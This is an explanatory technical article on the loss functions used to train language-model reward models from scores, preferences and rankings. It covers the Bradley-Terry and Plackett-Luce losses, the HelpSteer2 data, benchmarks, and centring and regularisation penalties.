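# Loss functions for training reward models from scored or ranked answers

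## Reward models and the labels they are trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Developers of large language models need reward models because most requests, such as writing a helpful summary, have no automatic check like those for arithmetic or running code. They collect judgements, or labels, from people or other language models, and train a reward model to predict how unrated answers would be judged. Training uses a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's scores are, given the labels. Several families of loss are in use, and they differ in what they count as a mistake. Some count only putting two answers in the wrong order, while others also count a wrong distance between their scores, even when the order is right.

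### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token it computes a hidden state, a long vector that encodes the text so far. Its last layer, the language-modelling head, turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers remove this head and put in its place a linear layer that maps the hidden state to a single number:

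r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the hidden state at the answer's last token, and w and b are the weights of the new layer. The last token is the natural place to compute a score because only its hidden state depends on the whole answer. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) equates this to the compute needed to generate one token. A language model that writes out a comparison before giving its verdict can need to generate hundreds of tokens.

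The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model, called the policy, writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models this way in *RewardBench 2*, drawing 16 answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to filter data, keeping only the higher-scoring answers for further training.

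These uses place different demands on the score. Best-of-n only requires the best answer to a prompt to score highest. A filter that keeps every answer scoring above 3 requires a 3 to mean roughly the same thing for a cookery question as for a tax question. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that a model trained only on comparisons does not guarantee this. Its scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt.

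Training repeats one step many times. The loss function turns a batch of scores and labels into a number L, which is large where they disagree. The gradient of L gives, for every parameter of the network, how fast L would rise if that parameter grew a little, and the training algorithm moves the parameters a small distance the other way. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over the answers in the batch:

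∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂rᵢ) · (∂rᵢ/∂θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and rᵢ for the score of answer i. The factor ∂rᵢ/∂θ depends on the network and the text. The choice of loss enters only through ∂L/∂rᵢ, the push on each score, and so this derivative is what to compare when two losses look different on paper.

If raters gave an answer a 4 and the model gives it a 2, the squared error loss is (2 − 4)² = 4, and its derivative with respect to the model's score is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4. Because the derivative is negative, a higher score would lower the loss, so the training step raises the score. At a score of 3.9, the derivative is only −0.2, so the score changes much less. A loss based on comparisons has a derivative for each of the two answers' scores, and training on it typically raises the better answer's score and lowers the worse one's.

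### Four kinds of label

Raters can score a single answer, usually on a short scale such as 0 to 4. They can also compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. This label is a binary preference, and the better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A graded preference also records how much better the chosen answer is, for instance slightly better (level 1), better (level 2) or much better (level 3). Raters can also rank three or more answers to the same prompt.

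Suppose one prompt has three answers, A, B and C. Raters score them 4, 3 and 1, rank them in that order, and judge A much better than C. A reward model partway through training scores them 2, 1 and 0.

| Kind of label | Labels for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Score per answer | A = 4, B = 3, C = 1 |
| Binary preference | A over B, B over C, A over C |
| Graded preference | A over C at level 3 (much better) |
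| Ranking | A, then B, then C |
| *Reward model's current scores* | *A = 2, B = 1, C = 0* |

Many losses use the score gap, written Δ, which is the reward model's score for one answer minus its score for another. In the example, Δ is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. Whether this model needs correcting depends on the type of label. It ranks the answers correctly, but its scores for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 1 points lower than the raters' scores. It also places B equally far from A and C, whereas the raters put B twice as far from C as from A.

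Detailed labels are easy to convert into less detailed ones. Subtracting one answer's score from another's gives a difference, and the sign of the difference gives a binary preference. On a five-point scale, two answers can receive 25 combinations of scores, which reduce to nine possible differences and then to three outcomes (better, worse or tied). Subtraction removes the level of the scores, so two good answers rated 4 and 3 become indistinguishable from two bad ones rated 1 and 0. Taking the sign also removes the size of the difference. Ratings of 2, 1 and 0 would produce the same three binary preferences as ratings of 4, 3 and 1, so the preferences do not contradict the example model's scores.

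A ranking can be split into pairs without losing the order, but the pairs are not independent. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which makes 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that these pairs are highly correlated. If a ranking puts A over B and B over C, then A over C follows, so a training set that treats all three pairs as separate evidence counts some of the labeller's work twice.

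Converting binary preferences into scores requires inventing numbers, because a preference only records which answer is better. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) needed numerical targets for one of their models but had only chosen and rejected answers. They placed the two targets symmetrically around zero, always the same distance apart, so a pair of nearly equal answers got the same targets as a pair in which one answer was much better. When developers start with scored or graded data, the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to keep only which answer is better and discard the rest.

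### One dataset with both ratings and preferences

Most public datasets contain either scores or comparisons, but not both, so researchers can't use them to measure what is lost in converting one to the other. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is an exception because its raters both scored the answers and compared them.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and obtained two answers to each prompt, mostly from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 raters in the United States, whom NVIDIA recruited through the data company Scale AI, scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A helpfulness score of 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three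 helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

The team then filtered heavily. It kept the three ratings in closest agreement, the vendor removed the work of raters who were consistently out of line, and about 10% of the samples went because their raters still differed by more than two points. Roughly half of all annotations fell away in the process, leaving 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791, as measured by Cohen's kappa, a statistic on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. (The team used a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

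The preferences came from the same exercise, though NVIDIA published them some months later, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After scoring both answers, raters chose among seven options: response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, the same three for response 2, or neither response is valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look harder at small differences. Scale AI sent each task to three to five people. For the final label, the team took the three most similar judgements, on a scale from −3 to 3, and rounded their mean to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks in which those three judgements differed by more than two points. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose mean rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 preference pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

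Raw agreement on the preferences was only 0.489, and the filtering raised it to 0.878. Much of the apparent reliability therefore comes from removing the cases on which people disagreed, so a loss that performs well on these pairs has done so on unusually clean labels.

The preference labels closely match the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90 across the dataset, this time including the zero-preference samples. Slight preferences most often (58.0% of the time) come with a difference of one point, and strong preferences nearly always (93.4%) come with a difference of three or four. The pair A and C in the example above, rated 4 and 1 and labelled "much better", is therefore typical.

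The exceptions occur mostly where a five-point scale is too coarse. Among pairs whose answers received the same helpfulness score, 45.5% still show a consistent preference for one answer. Anyone who derives preferences from the ratings has to discard these pairs or call them ties, although the raters could tell the answers apart. Also, 7.4% of samples have a rating difference of a point or more but no overall preference, which the team attributes to disagreement among raters that cancels out in the average. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found preferences derived from ratings "comparatively lackluster" for training on comparisons. They guess that people who rate answers one at a time have different expectations of the task from people who compare them.

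A correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well the conversion works. The HelpSteer2 raters scored both answers and stated their preference in the same task, which encouraged consistency, and the filtering removed many of the doubtful cases. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports much worse agreement, with ratings and rankings of the same answers leading to contradictory preferences in about 60% of cases. Ties seem to account for a good part of this disagreement. Human raters left 40.8% of comparisons tied when they gave scores and 30.9% when they ranked. When the scores differed, the rankings agreed with them more often than they disagreed.

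Evidence from another field shows how hard it is to establish that comparisons are more reliable labels than scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of images, panels of five agreed unanimously on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of images. However, the comparison offered three outcomes and the rating scale five. Five people choosing at random would be unanimous about eight times as often with three options as with five, which is close to the observed ratio. The study itself presents the figures only as descriptive context.

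Almost every dataset also converts several people's judgements into a single label. A mean helpfulness of 2 can come from three raters who all gave a 2, or from raters who gave 0, 2 and 4, and a loss function that receives only the mean treats both cases the same. Wang, He and colleagues examined a companion set to HelpSteer2 that preserves the individual ratings. The helpfulness ratings of a single answer differed by two points or more in 43.49% of examples, and in 24.34% the answer received both low and high ratings.

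### Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing yields 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so the model in the example, which gets all three of its pairs right, would do just as well with scores of 2, 1.99 and −50. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, applies this test to 2,985 prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The best models have little room to improve on it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reached 97.8%, and found across 31 open models that a rise from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably bring gains on other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went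 with worse results after reinforcement learning.

RewardBench 2 (2025) is harder than the original, and models score about 20 points lower on it. In five of its six domains, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers ("Name a color of the rainbow") and does take the size of the gaps between scores into account. The gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Liu and colleagues' best model scores 86.5% on the whole benchmark. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tested on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks that are now standard: PPE, which covers human preferences and verifiable correctness; RMB, which includes best-of-n selection; RM-Bench, which pairs a sound answer with a more polished one that contains an error; and JudgeBench, which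 consists of difficult pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still uses the original RewardBench, alongside RM-Bench.

Specialised benchmarks are harder. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports, and some of its tasks count as correct only if the model ranks three or four reports in exactly the right order. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that scores 96.4% on RewardBench scores between 30% and 68% on these tasks. To test whether benchmark scores predict performance in use, Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, which they tried with 17 models, the scores predicted results only roughly, and mainly at the low-scoring end.

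## The pairwise logistic loss and the case for it

Most reward models learn from binary preferences with the same loss, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a chosen and a rejected answer to one prompt, with score gap Δ, the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. σ(0) is 0.5, large positive numbers give values near 1, and large negative numbers give values near 0. The loss is therefore small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. This loss is called the pairwise logistic loss. It is also called the Bradley-Terry loss, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano and colleagues brought it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and Stiennon and colleagues applied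 it to summaries written by language models in 2020.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from a simple model of how a rater compares two answers. Each answer has an unobserved true quality, q. The rater's impression of answer A is q_A + ε_A, where the error ε_A reflects the rater's haste, misunderstanding or taste. The rater prefers A to B if A makes the better impression, which happens when ε_B − ε_A is less than the difference in quality, d = q_A − q_B. The probability of this depends on d and on the distribution of the errors.

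Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)). If the error for A is t, the rater prefers A whenever the error for B is below t + d. Averaging over all values of t gives

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−e^(−(t+d))) · e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) dt

and the substitution s = e^(−t) simplifies the integral, which now runs from 0 to infinity:

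P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) ds = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

Bradley and Terry write the model as a ratio. If each answer has strength u = e^q, then A beats B with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B), so an answer three times as strong as its rival has a 75% chance of winning.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind this model. Every answer has one fixed quality, and a rater's choice depends on the two qualities and the rater's personal biases. The difference between the biases has the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. They add that assuming only logistic differences would be awkward with three or more answers, because a sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic. Independent Gumbel errors for each answer avoid this problem. A single quality per answer rules out cycles,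 in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Because the loss assumes equal noise everywhere, a score gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scored answer, whatever the prompt. The gap therefore measures how much raters agree, which can differ from how much better the answer is. If two essays are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the clean copy, so the model has to give them a large gap even though the difference is trivial. Two very different poems may split the raters evenly and have a gap of zero.

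The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, with Gaussian errors in place of Gumbel ones. If the difference between the two errors has a standard normal distribution, the chance of preferring A is Φ(d), the area under the normal curve to the left of d. When the logistic and Gaussian curves are scaled to the same spread, they nearly coincide for answers with close scores. At d = 1, the logistic curve gives 73.1% and the Gaussian 70.9%. They differ more in the tails. At d = 6, the chance that a rater picks the worse answer is about 1 in 400 under the logistic model and about 1 in 2,100 under the Gaussian, so a surprising label moves the scores less under the logistic model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

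To get from this model to a loss, the reward model's scores take the place of the unknown qualities. If the model has a gap of Δᵢ on pair i, it assigns probability σ(Δᵢ) to the choice the rater actually made. For independent choices, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and the maximum likelihood method looks for the parameters that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the problem into minimisation:

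L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(Δᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−Δᵢ))

Both forms appear in the literature. Lambert warns that the logarithm has to come before the average, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. For example, with two pairs, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the raters' choices has a slightly higher average than one that assigns 0.49 to both. But the probability of observing both choices is about 0.01 under the first model and 0.24 under the second, so maximum likelihood favours the second.

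### The gradient

The gap Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 1. The derivative is therefore σ(Δ) − 1 with respect to the chosen score and 1 − σ(Δ) with respect to the rejected score. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with gradients of equal size, 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model gives to the rater preferring the rejected answer.

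| Gap Δ | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however badly the model misorders a pair, and it shrinks quickly once the order is right. It never reaches zero, though, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when the order is correct by a wide margin.

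In the example from the previous section, the model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. The loss is 0.313 for A over B and for B over C, where the gap is 1, and 0.127 for A over C, where the gap is 2. A's gradients add up to −0.388 because it wins both its comparisons, and C's add up to +0.388 because it loses both. B gets +0.269 for losing to A and −0.269 for beating C, which cancel out. A training step therefore raises A's score, lowers C's and leaves B's halfway between them, although the raters' scores put B closer to A.

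The change in the network's parameters also depends on the text. If only the final linear layer is trainable, the gradient for its weights w is

∂L/∂w = (σ(Δ) − 1) · (h_c − h_r)

where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the update scales with the distance between the two answers' representations as well as with the prediction error. Two solutions to a sum that differ in one decisive digit may have almost the same hidden state. A misordered pair of this kind can then change the network less than a correctly ordered pair whose answers look very different. Xie and colleagues propose a normalised loss, NormBT, to counteract the imbalance.

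### The case for the loss

One argument for the pairwise loss is that people compare more consistently than they rate. This is reasonable to expect because some raters are harsher than others. A rater who takes a point off every answer distorts all their ratings but none of their comparisons, since the bias cancels out when they compare two answers. The argument is common, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Before filtering, the HelpSteer2 raters agreed only slightly more on preferences than on helpfulness scores, and the two scales had different numbers of options. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. That is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of demonstrations, but it does little to favor comparisons over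 ratings, since rating doesn't require writing an answer either.

The loss is also simple. It takes one line of code, the log-sigmoid of the difference between two scores, and has no settings to tune. Developers do not need to decide what a rating of 3 means or whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. Liu, Shi and Sun note that if the hidden states are fixed and only the linear layer learns, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference h_c − h_r, a method statisticians have understood for decades. The same likelihood also extends to rankings of three or more answers.

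A less obvious advantage is that binary labels can reveal how much better an answer is, provided there are enough of them. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer A to B. The expected loss on this pair is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

and it is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, that is, when Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). If 75% of raters prefer A, the best gap is 1.10. If 95% do, it is 2.94. No rater has to report the strength of a preference, because the model can infer it from the rate of disagreement. This is the strongest reply to the complaint that binary labels throw information away. It depends on disagreement being a good guide to differences in quality, and on the disagreement still being in the data. A dataset that merges three judgements into one label, as HelpSteer2 does, has removed much of it.

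Another difficulty for the reply is that most preference datasets use each answer in only one comparison, so nobody observes p for any particular pair. The model must pool evidence from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues' theorem addresses whether the model can do this well enough to recover the true qualities.

### Convergence with one comparison per answer

Statisticians developed the Bradley-Terry model for competitors who meet many times, as language models do on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two models. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 per model. In theory, estimating the strengths of N competitors from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model's training set typically has N/2 comparisons for N answers. HelpSteer2, for example, has 6,766 training pairs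 containing 13,532 answers. For that many answers, N log N is about 129,000, which is about 19 times the number of pairs (ignoring the constant in the bound).

A reward model computes an answer's score from features of its text, so each comparison also carries information about similar answers. If each answer had its own free parameter for quality, the comparisons would provide too little information to estimate it, since each one shows only which of two answers won. Sports statisticians similarly predict a new team's strength from its line-up or budget. The approach dates back at least to 1973, when Springall modelled strength as a linear function of features.

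Sun and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks. They prove that the estimated preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Apart from the Bradley-Terry model itself, the theorem has these conditions:

- A fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and answer into d numbers between 0 and 1, and the true quality depends on those numbers alone.
- Quality is a smooth function of the embedding, with a smoothness level β (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives).
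- Near-certain preferences are rare. The share of pairs in which one side's chance of winning is below t is at most C·t^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and a higher value means fewer lopsided pairs.
- The reward model is a feed-forward network whose units output zero below a threshold (ReLU units). Its weights are at most 1 in size, most of them are zero, and its depth and width grow with n at prescribed rates.
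- Training ends close to the lowest loss the network could reach, and the shortfall shrinks as n grows.

Under these conditions, the error in the predicted probabilities is at most a constant times φ · D · log²(n), where D is the depth of the network and φ shrinks in proportion to

n^(−k), with k = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d)

The error is the average log ratio of true to predicted probabilities, capped so that a single prediction near zero cannot make it infinite. The gap is the inverse sigmoid of the probability, so accurate probabilities imply accurate gaps. The estimated qualities therefore converge to the true ones up to an additive constant.

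Converting probabilities to gaps multiplies errors in the probability p by roughly 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when raters are evenly split and 101 when 99% of them agree. Sun and colleagues conclude that the answers being compared should be fairly similar in quality.

The theorem is a limited defence of current practice. It shows that having only one comparison per answer does not in itself prevent a model from learning the true qualities, but it gives no assurance about any realistic amount of data. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With d = 4,096, β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent k is about 0.001, and halving φ would take 2^1025 times as much data. If 20 features were enough to determine quality, it would take 64 times as much. The practical value of the result therefore depends on the useful features being few, which may well be true but which the theorem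 does not prove. The proof also assumes a fixed embedding, whereas developers usually train the whole network, which changes the embedding.

### Scores without a zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any amount C(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x therefore leaves it unchanged:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x doesn't change the loss, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 have the same loss as 102, 101 and 100. The constant can differ for every prompt. The gradient doesn't correct it, because the gradients with respect to the two scores in a pair always sum to zero. The constant instead depends on the network's starting point and on side effects of training on other prompts, and more data of the same kind won't determine it.

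This is harmless for many uses. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to one prompt, so the constant cancels. It also cancels in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score. The constant does matter for a filter with a fixed threshold.

Ensembles of reward models also have this problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of several reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. One cautious method is to take the minimum score. But if one model's scores for a prompt are all 100 points higher than another's, the higher-scoring model never supplies the minimum and so has no influence. The median has a similar weakness.

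Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, and Sun and colleagues' theorem does not require the two answers to share a prompt. They tested this in simulation, using an existing reward model in place of human raters and 40,000 comparisons in each training set. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better answers in best-of-n sampling than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the answers to a single prompt were very similar, as randomly drawn answers tended to be. It is unclear how well the result would hold with human raters. The simulated rater assigned a score to every answer, while a person would have to judge whether a recipe answers its prompt better than a tax explanation answers a different one.

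### Gaps without limit

The scale of the scores can also drift. If a model orders every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number greater than 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss. In the example, the total loss over the three pairs is 0.753 for scores of 2, 1 and 0. It falls to 0.272 for 4, 2 and 0, and to about 0.0001 for 20, 10 and 0. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite set of scores is best. A misordered pair would limit this growth, because its loss rises as the scores are scaled up.

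Statisticians call data separable when some setting of the parameters orders every pair as labeled. Preference data for large reward models will often be separable, even when many labels are wrong. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 8,192 features in its last hidden state, more than the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2. If the differences h_c − h_r are linearly independent, the final linear layer alone could fit any set of labels, including random ones. The rest of the network adds far more capacity.

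This weakens the argument that the loss recovers the strength of preferences from disagreement. If 75% of raters would prefer answer A in a pair, the ideal reward gap is 1.10. But if the dataset contains only one label for that pair, the loss on it keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the labeled answer. The model stays near 1.10 only if it cannot distinguish the pair from similar ones with the opposite label. Filtering out disagreement makes labels more reliable, but it also removes the conflicting labels that would limit the gaps.

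Sun and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues (2023) with showing what can follow. Their target was direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry model to the policy itself without training a separate reward model, and which can overfit badly when the sampled preferences are deterministic. The mechanism is easiest to see in ordinary RLHF, where a penalty of strength τ discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. For two answers A and B, the policy that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

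π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · e^(Δ/τ)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities of each answer under the policy and the reference model. With τ = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.4, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. As the gap tends to infinity, the policy stops producing B altogether, however large τ is. A slight but consistent preference in the data can thus switch off the penalty that was supposed to keep the policy in check.

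In practice the gap grows slowly, because the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ). Under plain gradient descent, each further unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, so stopping early limits the gaps. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train reward models for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Stopping early keeps the scores finite, but their scale then depends on the learning rate and training length as well as on the raters.

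Scores can also grow without bound in related models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, reports that scores for both chosen and rejected answers reached extreme values during training without a penalty but stayed bounded with one. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), arguments written by a language model compete in small tournaments, and an argument that wins or loses all its comparisons would get an infinite score without a prior that pulls every score towards a neutral value. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty on departures from a prior distribution and proves that its loss then has a single, finite minimum.

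### Centring penalties

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the missing zero point by adding a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + η(r_c + r_r)²

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and η is a small positive number. Scores of 102 and 100 would now incur a large penalty, while scores of 1 and −1, which have the same gap, would incur none. Different reward models therefore end up with the same zero point for a prompt, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningful.

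The zero point is still only a convention. A prompt with two excellent answers and a prompt with two poor ones both end up with scores centred on zero, so the penalty doesn't help a filter that needs an absolute standard. The penalty also doesn't limit the gap when each answer belongs to a single pair, because the two scores can move apart symmetrically without increasing it. If the same answers appear in several pairs, it does restrain the gaps. For A, B and C, all three pairwise sums can be zero only if all three scores are zero. Models with a common zero point can still give different answers the highest score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments on summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored a different answer out of 16 highest more than half the time, although their accuracy on held-out pairs was almost the same.

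Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, apply the constraint to a whole training batch. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation pushes the sum of all scores in the batch towards zero, and can be written as a penalty λ(Σᵢ rᵢ)². They were more concerned with overfitting than with the zero point. In their analysis, reward models generalise poorly mainly because the lengths of the hidden-state vectors become too dispersed. The score is a linear function of the hidden state, so a very long vector can produce an extreme score.

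A single extreme score shifts the batch total and is therefore penalized, but extreme scores of opposite sign cancel out, as do the constants of different prompts. As written, the constraint is therefore looser than Eisenstein and colleagues' version, and it sets no upper limit on the gap. Any gain in robustness must come from how the constraint affects the hidden states during training, which cannot be established from the formula alone.

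A penalty on each score separately restrains both the zero point and the scale. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, use the squared scores, with a coefficient c of 0.01. For one chosen and one rejected answer, the penalty is

c(r_c² + r_r²) = (c/2)(r_c + r_r)² + (c/2)(r_c − r_r)²

The right-hand side contains Eisenstein and colleagues' term plus a penalty on the squared gap. This penalty gives the loss a finite minimum, at the gap where σ(−Δ) = cΔ. For c = 0.01 this gap is about 3.4, close to the gap of around 4 that Fan and colleagues observed in training. It corresponds to a probability of 97%, so a model at this minimum would not assign a higher probability even if every rater agreed. The scale of the rewards therefore depends partly on the choice of c, not only on the data.

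*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) derives nearly the same penalty in a more intuitive way. Each competitor wins one game and loses one against an imaginary opponent of strength zero, and each of these games has weight ρ. This adds −ρ[log σ(r) + log σ(−r)] to the loss for each competitor with score r, which for small scores is a constant plus ρr²/4. With ρ = 1, a single real comparison between two answers produces a score gap of 1.06, whereas the gap would be infinite without the penalty.

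Fan and colleagues also measured the effect of centring in a setting with especially noisy labels. They split web documents about mathematics in two and treated the true continuation as the chosen answer and continuations from other passages as rejected ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way gained 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 with the centring penalty and 6.4 without it. The uncentred model had slightly higher peak gains on the mathematics and safety subsets, and on the remaining subsets taken together. These figures are the best values reached during training, presumably at different moments, which would explain why the overall result still favours centring. The 1.3-point difference between the overall peaks is weak evidence that centring helps.

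The results in best-of-n sampling are more persuasive. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the centred model improved the best accuracy by more than 5 points over an untrained reward model, and the uncentred one by 2.8. As the number of candidate answers grew, accuracy with the centred model rose and then levelled off, while accuracy with the uncentred model peaked early and eventually fell below that of picking an answer at random. Fan and colleagues suggest that unconstrained training produces occasional spurious high scores, which are more likely to appear among a larger number of candidates. The penalty may matter less for carefully labelled preferences, where there is less noise for training to amplify.

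## Losses for rankings of three or more answers

When raters rank several answers to a prompt, a reward model can be trained on the ranking in two ways. The first splits the ranking into all its pairs and adds up their pairwise logistic losses. The second assigns a probability to the whole ranking and minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. The second approach usually uses the Plackett-Luce model, which goes back to work by R. Duncan Luce (1959) and Robin Plackett (1975).

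### The Plackett-Luce model

Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, until one remains. Each choice follows a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. If r₁ is the score of the answer in first place and r_K that of the answer in last place,

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ e^(rₖ) / (e^(rₖ) + … + e^(r_K)), for k from 1 to K − 1

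If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 and a loss of 0.721, while the three pairwise losses sum to 0.753. The losses differ because the pairwise sum treats the comparisons as independent, which gives a 12.7% probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, that cannot occur in a ranking.

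The model of the rater is the same as in the two-answer case. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting the results produces a Plackett-Luce ranking (*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, 2026). The probability that A ranks above B is therefore still σ(Δ), regardless of the other answers on the list. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the Plackett-Luce model to comparisons ranked by preference strength.

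Rankings do not fix the zero point of the scores either. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce loss unchanged, as it does the pairwise loss. This contradicts the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that listwise models learn an absolute scale.

### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

OpenAI had InstructGPT's labellers rank up to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster, then split the rankings into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when these pairs were shuffled into one dataset. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch stopped the overfitting and considerably raised accuracy on held-out comparisons.

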